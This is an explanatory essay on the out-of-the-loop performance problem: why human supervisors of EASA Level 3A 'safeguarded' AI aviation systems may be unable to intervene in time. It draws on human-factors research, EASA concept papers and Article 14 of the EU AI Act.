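# The out-of-the-loop problem: why human supervisors of highly autonomous aircraft systems may be unable to intervene in time

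## What it means to be in, on or out of the control loop

The out-of-the-loop performance problem is that people who have been supervising automation are less able to notice when it fails, understand the failure and take over. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined the problem since the 1970s, first among pilots and later among plant operators, air traffic controllers and drivers. It now matters for regulation because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has defined a class of AI systems, Level 3A, that decide and act with full authority while a human keeps a limited power to override them when alerted. This power is a safeguard only if the human can use it in time.

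Suppose an uncrewed cargo aircraft has flown itself for four hours, and its supervisor on the ground has had little to do except watch a symbol move along a line on a map. An alert sounds because the aircraft has left the line and is descending. This may be a correct manoeuvre to avoid other traffic, which the supervisor should leave alone, or a fault that requires intervention. A pilot flying by hand would already know the height, the speed, the nearby traffic and how the aircraft had been handling. The supervisor has to gather that information while the aircraft continues to descend.

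### The loop and the person's place in it

The word "loop" comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a system in a desired state. A controller senses the situation, decides what to do, acts, and then senses the result, which informs the next decision. A pilot holding altitude by hand repeats this loop continuously. If the altimeter shows the aircraft fifty feet low, the pilot eases back on the controls, watches the needle rise and then relaxes the pressure. When an autopilot holds the altitude, the loop continues without the pilot. One of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" is in a 1972 American patent for automated aircraft control, which describes leaving the air traffic controller out of the loop while a computer directs the planes.

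For decades people used the phrase loosely. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, tried to fix its meaning. They were a working group of academics, carmakers and government researchers from Europe, North America and Japan, and they found at the outset that they disagreed among themselves about what "the loop" was. The definitions they settled on depend on whether the person physically controls the vehicle and whether the person is monitoring the situation:

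- **In the loop:** in physical control and monitoring the situation.
- **On the loop:** not in physical control, but monitoring the situation.
- **Out of the loop:** not monitoring the situation, with or without physical control.

By the last definition, a pilot whose hands are on the controls but whose mind is wandering is out of the loop. Merat and colleagues hold that monitoring requires both attention and an understanding of how the situation will develop, including what the automated system is doing. A supervisor can therefore stare at a display and still be out of the loop. They treat the three positions as regions on a continuum, so a person can drift from one to another without any event marking the change.

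The group also divides the control of a car into three loops: an inner loop of steering and braking, which takes fractions of a second to seconds; a middle loop of manoeuvres such as lane changes, which takes seconds to minutes; and an outer loop of navigation, which takes minutes to hours. Flying has much the same structure. A pilot who types a route into the flight computer and lets the autopilot follow it is in the outer loop but out of the inner one. Emergencies tend to begin in the inner and middle loops, where the pilot has the least time to get back in.

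Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, use the same three phrases differently, to classify systems by who authorises each action. With a human in the loop, the machine takes no action without that person's approval. With a human on the loop, the machine acts independently while the person receives status updates and gives guidance. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts alone, perhaps after some initial instructions. These categories describe the person's assigned role. A supervisor whose role is "on the loop" but who has been reading email for ten minutes is out of the loop in the sense used by Merat and colleagues. When someone has to intervene in time, their actual state matters more than their assigned role.

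Older work defines "out of the loop" more broadly. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, include everyone removed from direct, real-time control, even supervisors who watch diligently. Much of the experimental literature follows this usage, so a result about "out-of-the-loop operators" may concern people whom the later definition would place on the loop.

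### Situation awareness and how to measure it

The knowledge that the supervisor in the example lacked is called situation awareness. In the standard account, the engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving what is going on, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a pilot perceives that the left fuel tank holds much less than the right, comprehends that there is a leak and the aircraft can no longer reach its destination, and projects that in twenty minutes the nearest alternative airport will be out of reach as well.

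Each level of awareness builds on the one before, and awareness can fail at any of them. A supervisor may read every number on the screen correctly and still not know what is wrong. A louder alarm or a larger display will not help much then, because the first level, perceiving the information, is already intact.

The best-known way to measure situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks the operator questions with right and wrong answers. Kaber and Endsley ran four ten-minute trials and measured awareness in two of them, with three freezes at random moments. Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, used a simple set of questions in a simulated drive. When the scene froze, participants had to say which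 road user was in front of the car (a pedestrian), what had needed their attention (the pedestrian's intention to cross) and what would need extra attention or intervention if the simulation resumed (the car might hit the pedestrian). The questions test the three levels of situation awareness in order, with one point for each correct answer.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 systematic reviews, covering at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools, and found little evidence that most of the tools measure what they should. SAGAT and similar questioning techniques had the most extensive support, and the review suggests SAGAT as current best practice despite concerns about its usability. SAGAT pauses the task to question the operator, which is impossible with an airliner in flight, so studies of real operations have to rely on less direct signs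 such as eye movements, response times and errors.

The concept of situation awareness also has critics. Moens and colleagues report that it has no universally accepted operational definition, and they quote one objection that it is "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Others argue that the three levels divide a continuous cycle, in which expectations guide where people look and what they see revises those expectations. A third group attributes awareness to the whole system of people, tools and displays rather than to one person. The objection that the concept is just a label is strongest when someone infers lost awareness from an error and then uses it to explain the same error. SAGAT avoids this circularity because it measures awareness through the operator's answers to questions, separately from later performance. The three levels are still useful for the narrower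 question of what a supervisor knows at the moment of an alert, even if the mind does not work through them in sequence.

### What the machine does: stages and degree of automation

How much a supervisor needs to find out depends partly on how much the machine has been doing. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, note that designers had traditionally treated automation as a binary choice, giving each task either to the human or to the machine. Most researchers now grade it. A widely used scheme, which Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, divides a task into four stages. An encounter between two aircraft illustrates them:

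1. **Information acquisition.** Sensors pick up the other aircraft, and software brings it to the fore among the surrounding traffic.
2. **Information analysis.** Software combines the two flight paths and works out that they will pass too close.
3. **Decision.** Software selects a response, such as a climb.
4. **Action.** The flight controls carry out the climb.

A machine can do more or less at each stage. At the decision stage, for example, it may list several options for the pilot, choose one and carry it out unless the pilot vetoes it, or choose without consulting the pilot. The degree of automation rises when the machine does more within a stage or when automation extends to later stages.

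This gives only a ranking. One system can have a higher degree of automation than another, but there is no unit for measuring how much higher. Some pairs of systems cannot even be ranked, because the scheme has no rule for weighing automation at an early stage against automation at a later one. For example, one system might analyse traffic completely and leave the choice to the pilot, while another does a partial analysis and then suggests a manoeuvre. A Level 3A system is easier to place because it has full authority to decide and act, which puts it near the top of any such ranking.

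Kaber and Endsley use a different scale, with ten levels from manual control to full automation. It divides the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. At the ninth level, which they call supervisory control, the computer generates, selects and implements, and the human shares only the monitoring. At the tenth, the computer monitors alone. A person whose job is to respond when alerted falls somewhere between these two levels. Merat and colleagues describe the corresponding driver, who need only be ready for a request to take over, as out of the loop by design. They add that in practice such a driver may have to stay on the loop to be ready for the request.

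### The performance problem

Merat and colleagues insist on distinguishing being out of the loop, which is a position, from the out-of-the-loop performance problem, which is a loss of ability that may follow from it. A passenger asleep in the cabin is out of the loop but poses no problem, because nobody expects the passenger to fly. The problem arises when a person no longer controls the task but still has to step in if the machine fails.

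Evidence of the out-of-the-loop problem must also show that people respond later or worse than they would have while controlling the task themselves. A slow response to an emergency does not by itself show that automation did harm, because some emergencies would defeat any pilot. When Merat and colleagues wrote, they thought the effect on drivers was widely assumed "but currently without concrete evidence". The definitions alone do not show how large the loss is.

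Kaber and Endsley describe three ways the person falls short. The first is **late detection**. People removed from control are often slower to respond to a malfunction, and automation can make this worse by hiding the symptoms. In a case they cite from the 1980s, an engine on a Boeing 747 over the Pacific gradually lost power while the autopilot compensated. The crew did not notice the loss of power until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet.

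The second is **poor understanding**. The person knows that something is wrong but does not know what it is or how to fix it. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society in London, Endsley gives the example of the airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew had entered a waypoint that turned the aircraft off course. After they noticed the deviation, they spent several minutes trying to work out what the automation was doing. Endsley classes this as a loss of awareness at the second level, comprehension.

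The third is **poor manual control**, where the person knows what to do but does it badly because skills fade without use. Researchers test this by measuring return-to-manual performance, which is how well someone does the task by hand after the automation fails. A supervisor on the ground may have no control stick, in which case the equivalent skill is presumably choosing and entering the right command quickly.

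In an emergency, these shortfalls occur one after another, so their delays add up. An alert can shorten the first delay if it sounds, but it does much less to shorten the other two unless it also indicates what has happened and what to do. A rule that the human will intervene "upon alerting" therefore leaves most of the problem unsolved.

Overload is a different problem from being out of the loop, and the remedies for the two can conflict. Handing tasks to a machine helps a pilot who has more to do than one person can manage, but it makes matters worse for a supervisor who already has too little part in the task. Endsley describes the favourable condition as people who are involved and aware "but not overloaded", and observes that traditional automation deals with overload while neglecting involvement. The same person can still have both problems on the same day. Watching for rare events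 is tiring, as Endsley also points out, and an alert can turn a quiet shift into an overloaded one within seconds.

The out-of-the-loop problem differs from distrust, which tends to make people switch a system off or stop heeding it. Hobbs and Li mention a pilot who expected that a single mistake by an automatic ground-collision avoidance system would lead pilots to turn it off. Out-of-the-loop supervisors are more often complacent, which means they check a system less often than its real chance of failure warrants. Avetisyan and colleagues attribute the problem mostly to overtrust. That is probably too narrow, since Endsley's list of causes also includes passive processing of information and changes in the feedback that reaches the operator, and both could affect a supervisor who trusts the machine as much as it deserves. Distrust can still arise at the last moment. Avetisyan and colleagues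 note that drivers who are unaware of the situation tend to read a vehicle's unexpected behaviour as a malfunction. A supervisor who made the same mistake about the descending cargo aircraft might cancel the manoeuvre that was keeping it clear of other traffic.

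## What Level 3A asks of the human supervisor

EASA ranks AI systems by how much authority they leave to the people who work with them. It set out the ranking in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024 to show companies what evidence it expects to ask for before approving AI for aviation. The paper is not binding and its detailed guidance stops at Level 2, but its definitions of Level 3 show what the human's job is at Level 3A.

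### The ladder of authority

EASA defines authority as the ability of either the human or the AI system to make decisions without needing the other's approval. Its scale uses the four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens and grades how much control the human has over what the machine does automatically.

| Level | What the AI system does | Authority left to the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the human acquire and analyse information | Full |
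| 1B | Helps the human make decisions | Full |
| 2A | Takes directed decisions and acts automatically | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts automatically, supervised | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts automatically, safeguarded | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B | Decides and acts automatically, non-supervised | Not applicable |

If software suggests a radio frequency and the pilot confirms or corrects it, the system is Level 1B, because the pilot makes the choice. At Level 2A, the system may decide to continue an automatic landing, but the pilot can overrule it and go around. EASA's example of Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot on an aircraft with a reduced crew. It shares tasks with the human pilot, exchanges information in ordinary language and makes some of the decisions.

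From Level 2A upwards, four terms describe the human's role. *Directed* means that the human actively monitors the system and can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. *Supervised* also means that the human actively monitors the system and can intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions relatively independently while human and machine maintain a shared awareness of the situation. *Safeguarded* means that the human oversees the operation and, "upon alerting", can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it. *Non-supervised* means that no human takes part or can override the system.

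Human-factors researchers would call the person at Level 3A a supervisor, since that person is responsible for an automated system. EASA, however, uses "supervised" for Level 2B and only "safeguarded" for Level 3A, although its own example of Level 3A describes "an operator supervising a fleet" of drones. Someone who hears that a Level 3A aircraft flies under human supervision may picture the continuous watch of Level 2B, which the definition of Level 3A does not require.

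A system's level reflects the most authority it can exercise and, unlike an autopilot mode, does not change between phases of flight. If an aircraft's AI shared decisions with a pilot during take-off and flew under safeguard in the cruise, the system would be Level 3A throughout. Issue 02 classifies only systems that contain machine learning, so a conventional autopilot has no AI level, although the pilot watching it can fall out of the loop in the same way. Decades of research on older automation are therefore relevant to Level 3A, because the out-of-the-loop problem depends mostly on what the person has left to do, not on the kind of software.

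### From Level 2B to Level 3A

At Level 2, EASA treats the human's ability to intervene in every decision or action as "a strong prerequisite". At Level 3A, the human may override the system only where safety requires it. If the AI chose a long way round a storm, a supervisor at Level 2B could shorten the route to save fuel, but one at Level 3A could change it only if it was dangerous.

The definition of "safeguarded" also omits shared situation awareness. A Level 2B system has to keep the human's picture of the situation aligned with its own, which gives the human a head start when something goes wrong. A safeguarded system could meet its definition while telling the supervisor very little between alerts. The supervisor would then have to build all three levels of awareness after the alert sounded.

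Level 3A's wording on attention is also looser. The human at Level 2B must be able to "actively monitor" the system and is therefore on the loop, while the human at Level 3A "oversees" it and waits for an alert. A diligent supervisor may still watch closely, but the role allows someone to be out of the loop for most of a flight.

EASA illustrates the boundary with an operator who is responsible for a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. This is about the easiest intervention that Level 3A could involve, because the alert identifies the drone and the operator has only one response to consider, which needs no flying skill. If the drone is small and the ground below is clear, ending the flight by mistake may do little more than delay a delivery. The supervisor of the descending cargo aircraft has a harder choice, because the descent may be a correct manoeuvre and a large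 aircraft cannot simply stop.

Level 3A can also require much more than a stop command. EASA allows the human to revert to partial authority or to full authority, which is what a pilot has at Level 2A and below. The degree depends on the event and on the concept of operations, a document in which the applicant describes how people will use the system. A person who had been free to look away for hours might therefore have to take back every decision in the middle of the event that set off the alert. Two systems could both be Level 3A even if the supervisor only has to press a button in one and has to take command of an aircraft in the other. A judgement about whether a human could do the job therefore has to start from the particular concept of operations.

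For now, EASA separates Level 3A from Level 3B, the next level up, only by the presence of a human "in the loop of operations", so the machinery at both levels could be identical. EASA uses the phrase more loosely than Merat and colleagues, who would place an inattentive supervisor out of the loop. When a Level 3A supervisor cannot act in time, the aircraft is in the same position as a Level 3B aircraft for the length of that emergency.

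The supervisor's legal position is also unsettled. At Level 2 the human remains accountable for the operation. EASA wrote in 2024 that guidance for Level 3 would have to consider how the transfer of authority affects accountability, but it deferred the answer. The supervisor risks being blamed for an outcome they had the formal power, but no practical chance, to prevent.

### Remote and delegated oversight

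EASA took up Level 3 in Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which it published on 3 June 2026 and opened to comments until 12 August. In its announcement, EASA (2026) wrote that Level 3 applications open the way to operations in which the human is present remotely or not at all. It called the proposal a "vector of exploration", and the document has no more legal force than Issue 02.

The proposal introduces two forms of oversight for Level 3, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay explaining the proposal's opening chapters. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" emulates a watchful human.

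Remote oversight closely resembles the safeguarded role, but it removes an ambiguity. In Issue 02, the words "upon alerting" could mean that an alert is the usual prompt for an override, or that the human has no authority to override without one. If the person intervenes *only* when alerted, the second reading is correct. A supervisor who noticed a strange turn on the map, with no alarm sounding, would then have no clear authority to act. That would lose one of the benefits of having a person there, since people sometimes spot trouble that an alarm's designers did not foresee.

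Delegated oversight avoids slow human reactions by replacing the human monitor with a machine, which can check an aircraft's behaviour many times a second for hours and respond at once. However, the machine can fail along with the system it monitors. If both rely on an altimeter that wrongly shows a safe height, neither will detect that the aircraft is too low. The oversight system therefore needs independent sensors and data as well as independent software, and someone has to show that it detects the dangers a competent person would recognise. The arrangement seems best suited to Level 3B, where no human is involved, although a similar system could also provide the alerts that a Level 3A supervisor depends on.

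According to the essay, EASA designed both forms to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. This is a bold reading of Article 14 for delegated oversight, because people would design the oversight system and set its limits, but nobody would oversee the flight as it happened.

### The state of the rulemaking

Binding requirements will come from a separate rulemaking task, RMT.0742, which has so far concentrated on Levels 1 and 2. EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14. It covers human factors, ethics and AI assurance (the evidence that a system performs its function safely). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* says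 the proposal prepares the industry for requirements on AI-based assistance and human-AI teaming, EASA's names for Levels 1 and 2.

The comment period closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal, which EASA planned for 2026, would extend the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. The task's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, including those on drone operations, air operations, aircrew and air traffic management.

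The same terms of reference base the work on Issue 02, the guidance for Levels 1 and 2, so unless EASA widens the task, the second proposal will extend the rules to more kinds of aviation but not to Level 3A. A company that wanted to operate a Level 3A aircraft could consult definitions and draft guidance, but this process would set no requirement for how quickly the supervisor must be able to respond.

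EASA has been cautious even below Level 3A. In Issue 02, it said it would initially accept no machine-learning components at assurance levels A and B, the two highest for aircraft, which apply to functions whose failure would do the most harm. It promised to revisit this limit as experience accumulated. The limit would presumably also apply to a machine with full authority over the flight path, so the first Level 3A approvals are more likely to involve small drones than passenger aircraft.

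### Article 14 and the difficulty of testing it

Article 14 applies to aviation indirectly. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to high-risk AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws, including products under the EU's main aviation regulation. Article 14 is not one of those articles, and the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps this arrangement. Article 108 amends the aviation regulation so that aviation rules take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA is doing this through RMT.0742. How Article 14 will affect a Level 3A supervisor therefore depends largely on how EASA writes it into aviation rules.

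The article requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor its operation and detect anomalies. They must also be able to interpret its output, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

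Some of these requirements fit Level 3A badly. The requirement to monitor and detect anomalies suits a human on the loop, but in the safeguarded role detection is mainly left to the alerting system. A stop button is also a poor fit, because an aircraft in flight, unlike a factory robot, cannot reach a safe state by halting. The nearest equivalent is to land or enter a holding pattern, which requires time, fuel and working controls. Article 14 leaves room for adjustment, because the measures must be commensurate with the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use, but it sets no time within which the human must be able to act.

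Showing that a particular arrangement complies is harder still. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two approaches. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to ask whether the overseer has had adequate training and been warned about over-reliance, and whether there is a stop button. This takes few resources, but an operation could pass every item even if its supervisor would never press the button in time. The second is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period and researchers measure whether they notice its errors, intervene when they should and make the right corrections.

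Langer and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are expensive, that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the experiments after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its design was the best possible.

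Aviation is better placed than most fields to run such experiments. Langer and colleagues are concerned partly with goals such as fairness, where experts disagree about what counts as success. It is much easier to establish whether a supervisor kept two aircraft apart, and the industry already trains people in simulators. A fair test of Level 3A would still be demanding. A supervisor who faces five emergencies in an hour will expect another, so the test would have to reproduce hours in which nothing happens.

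EASA's guidance does not yet include a standard method for such a test. In *HUCAN*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues compared Issue 02 with the methods of SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management. They found that EASA lacked standardised ways to assess human factors and performance indicators specific to AI, and they recommended borrowing from SESAR's more developed procedures. SESAR funded the project, which may explain the preference for its methods. The lack of a standard method still matters at Level 3A, because the safety case depends partly on the human's performance.

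No convenient indicator would show how well the supervisor is monitoring the aircraft. The EU's data protection authority, the EDPS (2026), includes error detection rate and override frequency among the performance measures in its checklist for human intervention in automated decisions. The error detection rate would be informative at Level 3A if testers planted faults and counted how many the supervisor caught. Override frequency would reveal little, since overrides should be rare. A year without one could mean that the aircraft flew faultlessly or that the supervisor had stopped paying attention.

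In a paper for the conference of Asia-Pacific civil aviation chiefs, EASA (2026) wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It called for the human to have a clear and workable role that includes training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. It also suggested that, in early discussions, authorities ask applicants whether this role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and who remains responsible when advanced automation makes the decision. The paper does not set a standard for judging whether a role is realistic.

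### What "upon alerting" assumes

The safeguarded role works only if an alert comes, comes early enough, and reaches a person who can use it.

The definition of Level 3A does not specify what should detect a danger and trigger the alert. If the AI system monitors itself, the fault that misleads it may also keep it from raising the alarm. For instance, a system that overestimates the aircraft's height may not detect that the aircraft is too low. In its guidance for Levels 1 and 2, EASA asks designers to monitor whether the system is receiving data from outside the conditions it was built for, and to combine this monitoring with alerts. It notes that such monitoring can be relatively simple when the inputs are a few sensor readings, but much more complicated when they are camera images. Even a perfect monitor of this kind would miss some errors, because a machine-learning system can also go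 wrong under conditions it was built for.

An alert must come early enough for the supervisor to notice it, understand the situation, choose a response and send the command, and for the aircraft to respond. But the earlier an alert sounds, the less certain the danger is, and the more often the supervisor will investigate a problem that would have resolved itself. Whether enough time remains in a real emergency depends on how many seconds these steps take and how many are available, and EASA's definition gives neither figure.

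The last assumption is that the supervisor is at the controls, can tell a fault from a correct manoeuvre that merely looks alarming, and has an available action that is better than leaving the system alone. Because Level 3A permits overrides only of selected decisions and actions, the designer has to choose in advance which ones the supervisor can override. In an emergency that nobody foresaw, the selection may leave out the decision that matters, so even a supervisor who understood the problem in time would be unable to override it.

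## Why watching a machine weakens the watcher: the theory

A person in the safeguarded role at Level 3A has little to do until something goes wrong, and must then make a quick and correct decision. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, explained why people do badly in such jobs. Her five-page paper dealt mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck, and researchers who write about the supervision of AI still start from it.

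### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge begins with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The designer did not choose these tasks to suit a person or to fit together. They usually consist of monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, and automation removes the practice that maintains it. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have become a novice again. Such an operator also struggles to tell whether a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction caused an odd reading. The plant is probably behaving abnormally when the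 operator has to take over, so they need more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire the same skills. A supervisor also lacks knowledge of the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervisor who has to act at once has no time to do this.

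Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

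Bainbridge also calls the monitor's task contradictory and impossible. Companies install computers that can make decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account. The person therefore cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule them.

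That argument is too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A supervisor who could not have planned a route may still see that it crosses a mountain. One with a separate source of information, such as a radar picture that the AI does not receive, can also catch errors that the AI cannot detect. The argument holds best where the machine makes fast decisions that depend on many factors and the supervisor sees only what the machine reports.

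Bainbridge's advice depends on how fast a failure develops. If the process can safely wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual response is feasible. If it cannot wait more than a few seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Between these extremes, operators can "buy time" with responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

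### Six proposed causes

Bainbridge's account combines several mechanisms that later researchers have tried to separate. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, groups the causes of lost awareness under attention and trust, changes in feedback, and passive processing. Mind wandering and skill decay are the other mechanisms usually listed.

**Vigilance** is the ability to stay alert and focused on a task over time. It declines during a long watch for rare, unpredictable signals, even in a supervisor who expects the machine to fail. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) note in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* that monitoring is stressful and takes considerable mental effort. The decline therefore does not come simply from having nothing to do.

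**Complacency** concerns how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks checks a reliable machine less often and spends the time on the others. In the first experiment to demonstrate complacency, Parasuraman and colleagues found it only when participants had other tasks to perform. Checking a machine somewhat less is sensible when it seldom fails, so less checking is not always complacency.

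**Mind wandering** is attention to thoughts unrelated to the task. Gouraud and colleagues cite estimates that it takes up 24 to 60 percent of people's time. A complacent supervisor may be doing other useful work, while one whose mind is wandering may be looking at the display without taking it in. *The neurocognitive consequences of the wandering mind* describes an experiment in which a cue that directed people's attention sped up their responses when they were concentrating, but not when their minds were wandering. Mind wandering may also sustain itself. Smallwood and colleagues, whose model the 2017 review describes, suggest that shallow perception gives people a poor picture of the situation, which makes their surroundings less likely to hold their attention.

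The theory of **passive processing** is that even a fresh and attentive supervisor understands less than a person in control, because the supervisor does less with the information they take in. A person in control predicts what will happen, chooses an action and sees whether the prediction was right. A supervisor only has to compare readings with what they should be. Bainbridge observed that operators keep in mind the results of their own predictions and decisions rather than raw data, and a supervisor has had no reason to make those predictions and decisions.

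**Lost feedback** is a problem with the information that reaches the supervisor. Endsley notes that designers change feedback both intentionally and unintentionally. They may remove a reading that routine supervision does not require, or move the pilot to the ground without replacing the engine vibration that a pilot on board would feel. A controller that compensates for a fault also hides the symptoms, as the autopilot did when the Boeing 747 lost engine power over the Pacific. Bainbridge therefore argued that automatic systems should "fail obviously".

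**Skill decay** is usually the slowest of the six because it depends on how long a person goes without practice. It affects the mental skills of diagnosing a fault and choosing a response, as well as the handling of controls.

### Telling the causes apart

These explanations lead to different predictions about when performance should suffer and what should restore it.

| Cause | When the loss should be greatest | What should reduce it |
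|---|---|---|
| Declining vigilance | Late in a long watch | Breaks and shorter watches |
| Complacency | After a long run without failures, when other work competes for attention | Experience of failures, or less competing work |
| Mind wandering | During monotonous periods, even with eyes on the display | More frequent need to act |
| Passive processing | Whenever the machine makes the decisions, even early in a watch | A share in the decisions |
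| Lost feedback | When the machine conceals or compensates for symptoms | Restoring the missing information |
| Decay of skill | After a long period without practice | Practice by hand or in a simulator |

Suppose a rested supervisor who distrusts the machine and has no other work still takes longer to understand a failure than someone flying by hand. Fatigue and complacency could not explain the delay, but passive processing or lost feedback could. To help separate these two, an experimenter could give the supervisor every cue the pilot had. If the delay remained, passive processing would be the likelier cause. Skill decay would be an unlikely explanation if the delay appeared within an afternoon among people who had just learned the task.

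In real supervision, these causes usually occur together. As a watch goes on, the supervisor becomes more tired, has seen a longer run without failures and has gone longer without acting. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, describe a vicious cycle in which people who are not engaged in a task lose skill, become less sensitive to important signals and grow complacent, which reduces their awareness further. Organisations may then respond to poor interventions by automating more of the work.

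Two laboratory studies have begun to separate the causes. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) tested whether complacency causes mind wandering. Sixteen volunteers watched an autopilot steer a simulated drone around obstacles in two sessions of about 50 minutes. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 40 percent of encounters in one session and 7 percent in the other. About every two minutes, the participants reported on a second screen where their attention had been. They trusted the less reliable autopilot less, but their minds wandered about as often with either one. Across both sessions, unrelated thoughts rose from 30 percent of reports in the first ten minutes to 47 percent in the last ten.

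This suggests that distrust alone will not stop a supervisor's mind from wandering. But the sample was small, and even the better autopilot made five mistakes in 50 minutes, so the result may not hold for a machine that almost never fails. The effect of time is also uncertain. In a related experiment, reported in *Mind Wandering Influences EEG Signal in Complex Multimodal Environments*, rates of mind wandering stayed mostly stable over time.

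Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, separated the effects of a long session from those of a long wait. Twelve volunteers spent about 90 minutes judging an autopilot's actions, which came between 8 and 92 seconds apart. They responded more slowly after longer waits. Their eyes explored the display less both after long waits and late in the session, but other measures, including blinks and eyelid opening, differed between the two conditions. If the distinction holds outside the laboratory, a tired supervisor should benefit from rest and an idle one from having something to do. However, a Level 3A supervisor might go hours without acting, far longer than the waits in this study.

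### The automation conundrum

Endsley's **automation conundrum** (*From Here to Autonomy*, 2017) holds that as designers add automation to a system and make it more reliable and robust, its supervisors become less likely to know what they need to know and to be able to take over. More automation can mean that the machine performs more functions, works for longer, has more authority or completes longer sequences of tasks.

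A supervisor who works 1,000 hours a year watching a system that fails once in 100 hours on average will see about ten failures a year. That supervisor learns what failures look like, practises handling them and has reason to expect another soon. If the system instead fails once in 100,000 hours on average, and failures occur at random, the supervisor has roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing even one in a 30-year career. The job then provides almost no practice and gives the supervisor good reason to expect an uneventful day.

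False alarms widen the gap. Suppose both systems detect every failure but also produce one false alarm per 1,000 hours. Ten in eleven of the first supervisor's alarms would be real, but only about one in a hundred of the second's. If the second supervisor got into the habit of dismissing alarms, they would be right 99 percent of the time but would also dismiss the real alarm.

Despite the conundrum, the more reliable system is safer overall. In 100,000 hours, the first system would fail about 1,000 times, and a supervisor who handled 95 percent of those failures would leave 50 unhandled. The second system would fail about once, so it would be far safer even if its supervisor never succeeded. The danger lies in relying on a supervisor who cannot intervene. A safety case based on the second supervisor handling nine failures out of ten would give a rate of one unhandled failure per million hours.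 If the supervisor handled none, the true rate would be ten per million hours.

Robustness, the ability to cope with a wide range of conditions, also makes the supervisor's task harder. When designers build a machine to handle ordinary faults, the failures that remain tend to be unusual, so the supervisor meets fewer failures but is likely to find them harder. Endsley's conundrum describes the direction of the effect but not its size, and some of its causes may not depend on reliability. Passive processing, for instance, should weaken a supervisor's understanding however often the machine fails.

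### What learned AI systems add

Engineers write the rules for a conventional autopilot, and a pilot can study even complicated ones. A machine-learning system develops its behaviour from data, and *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) points out that even its developers may not know which features of a situation it is using. A supervisor has to infer from experience how the system behaves, and often gets it wrong. When the cargo aircraft begins to descend, the supervisor may have no rule to look up that would explain why.

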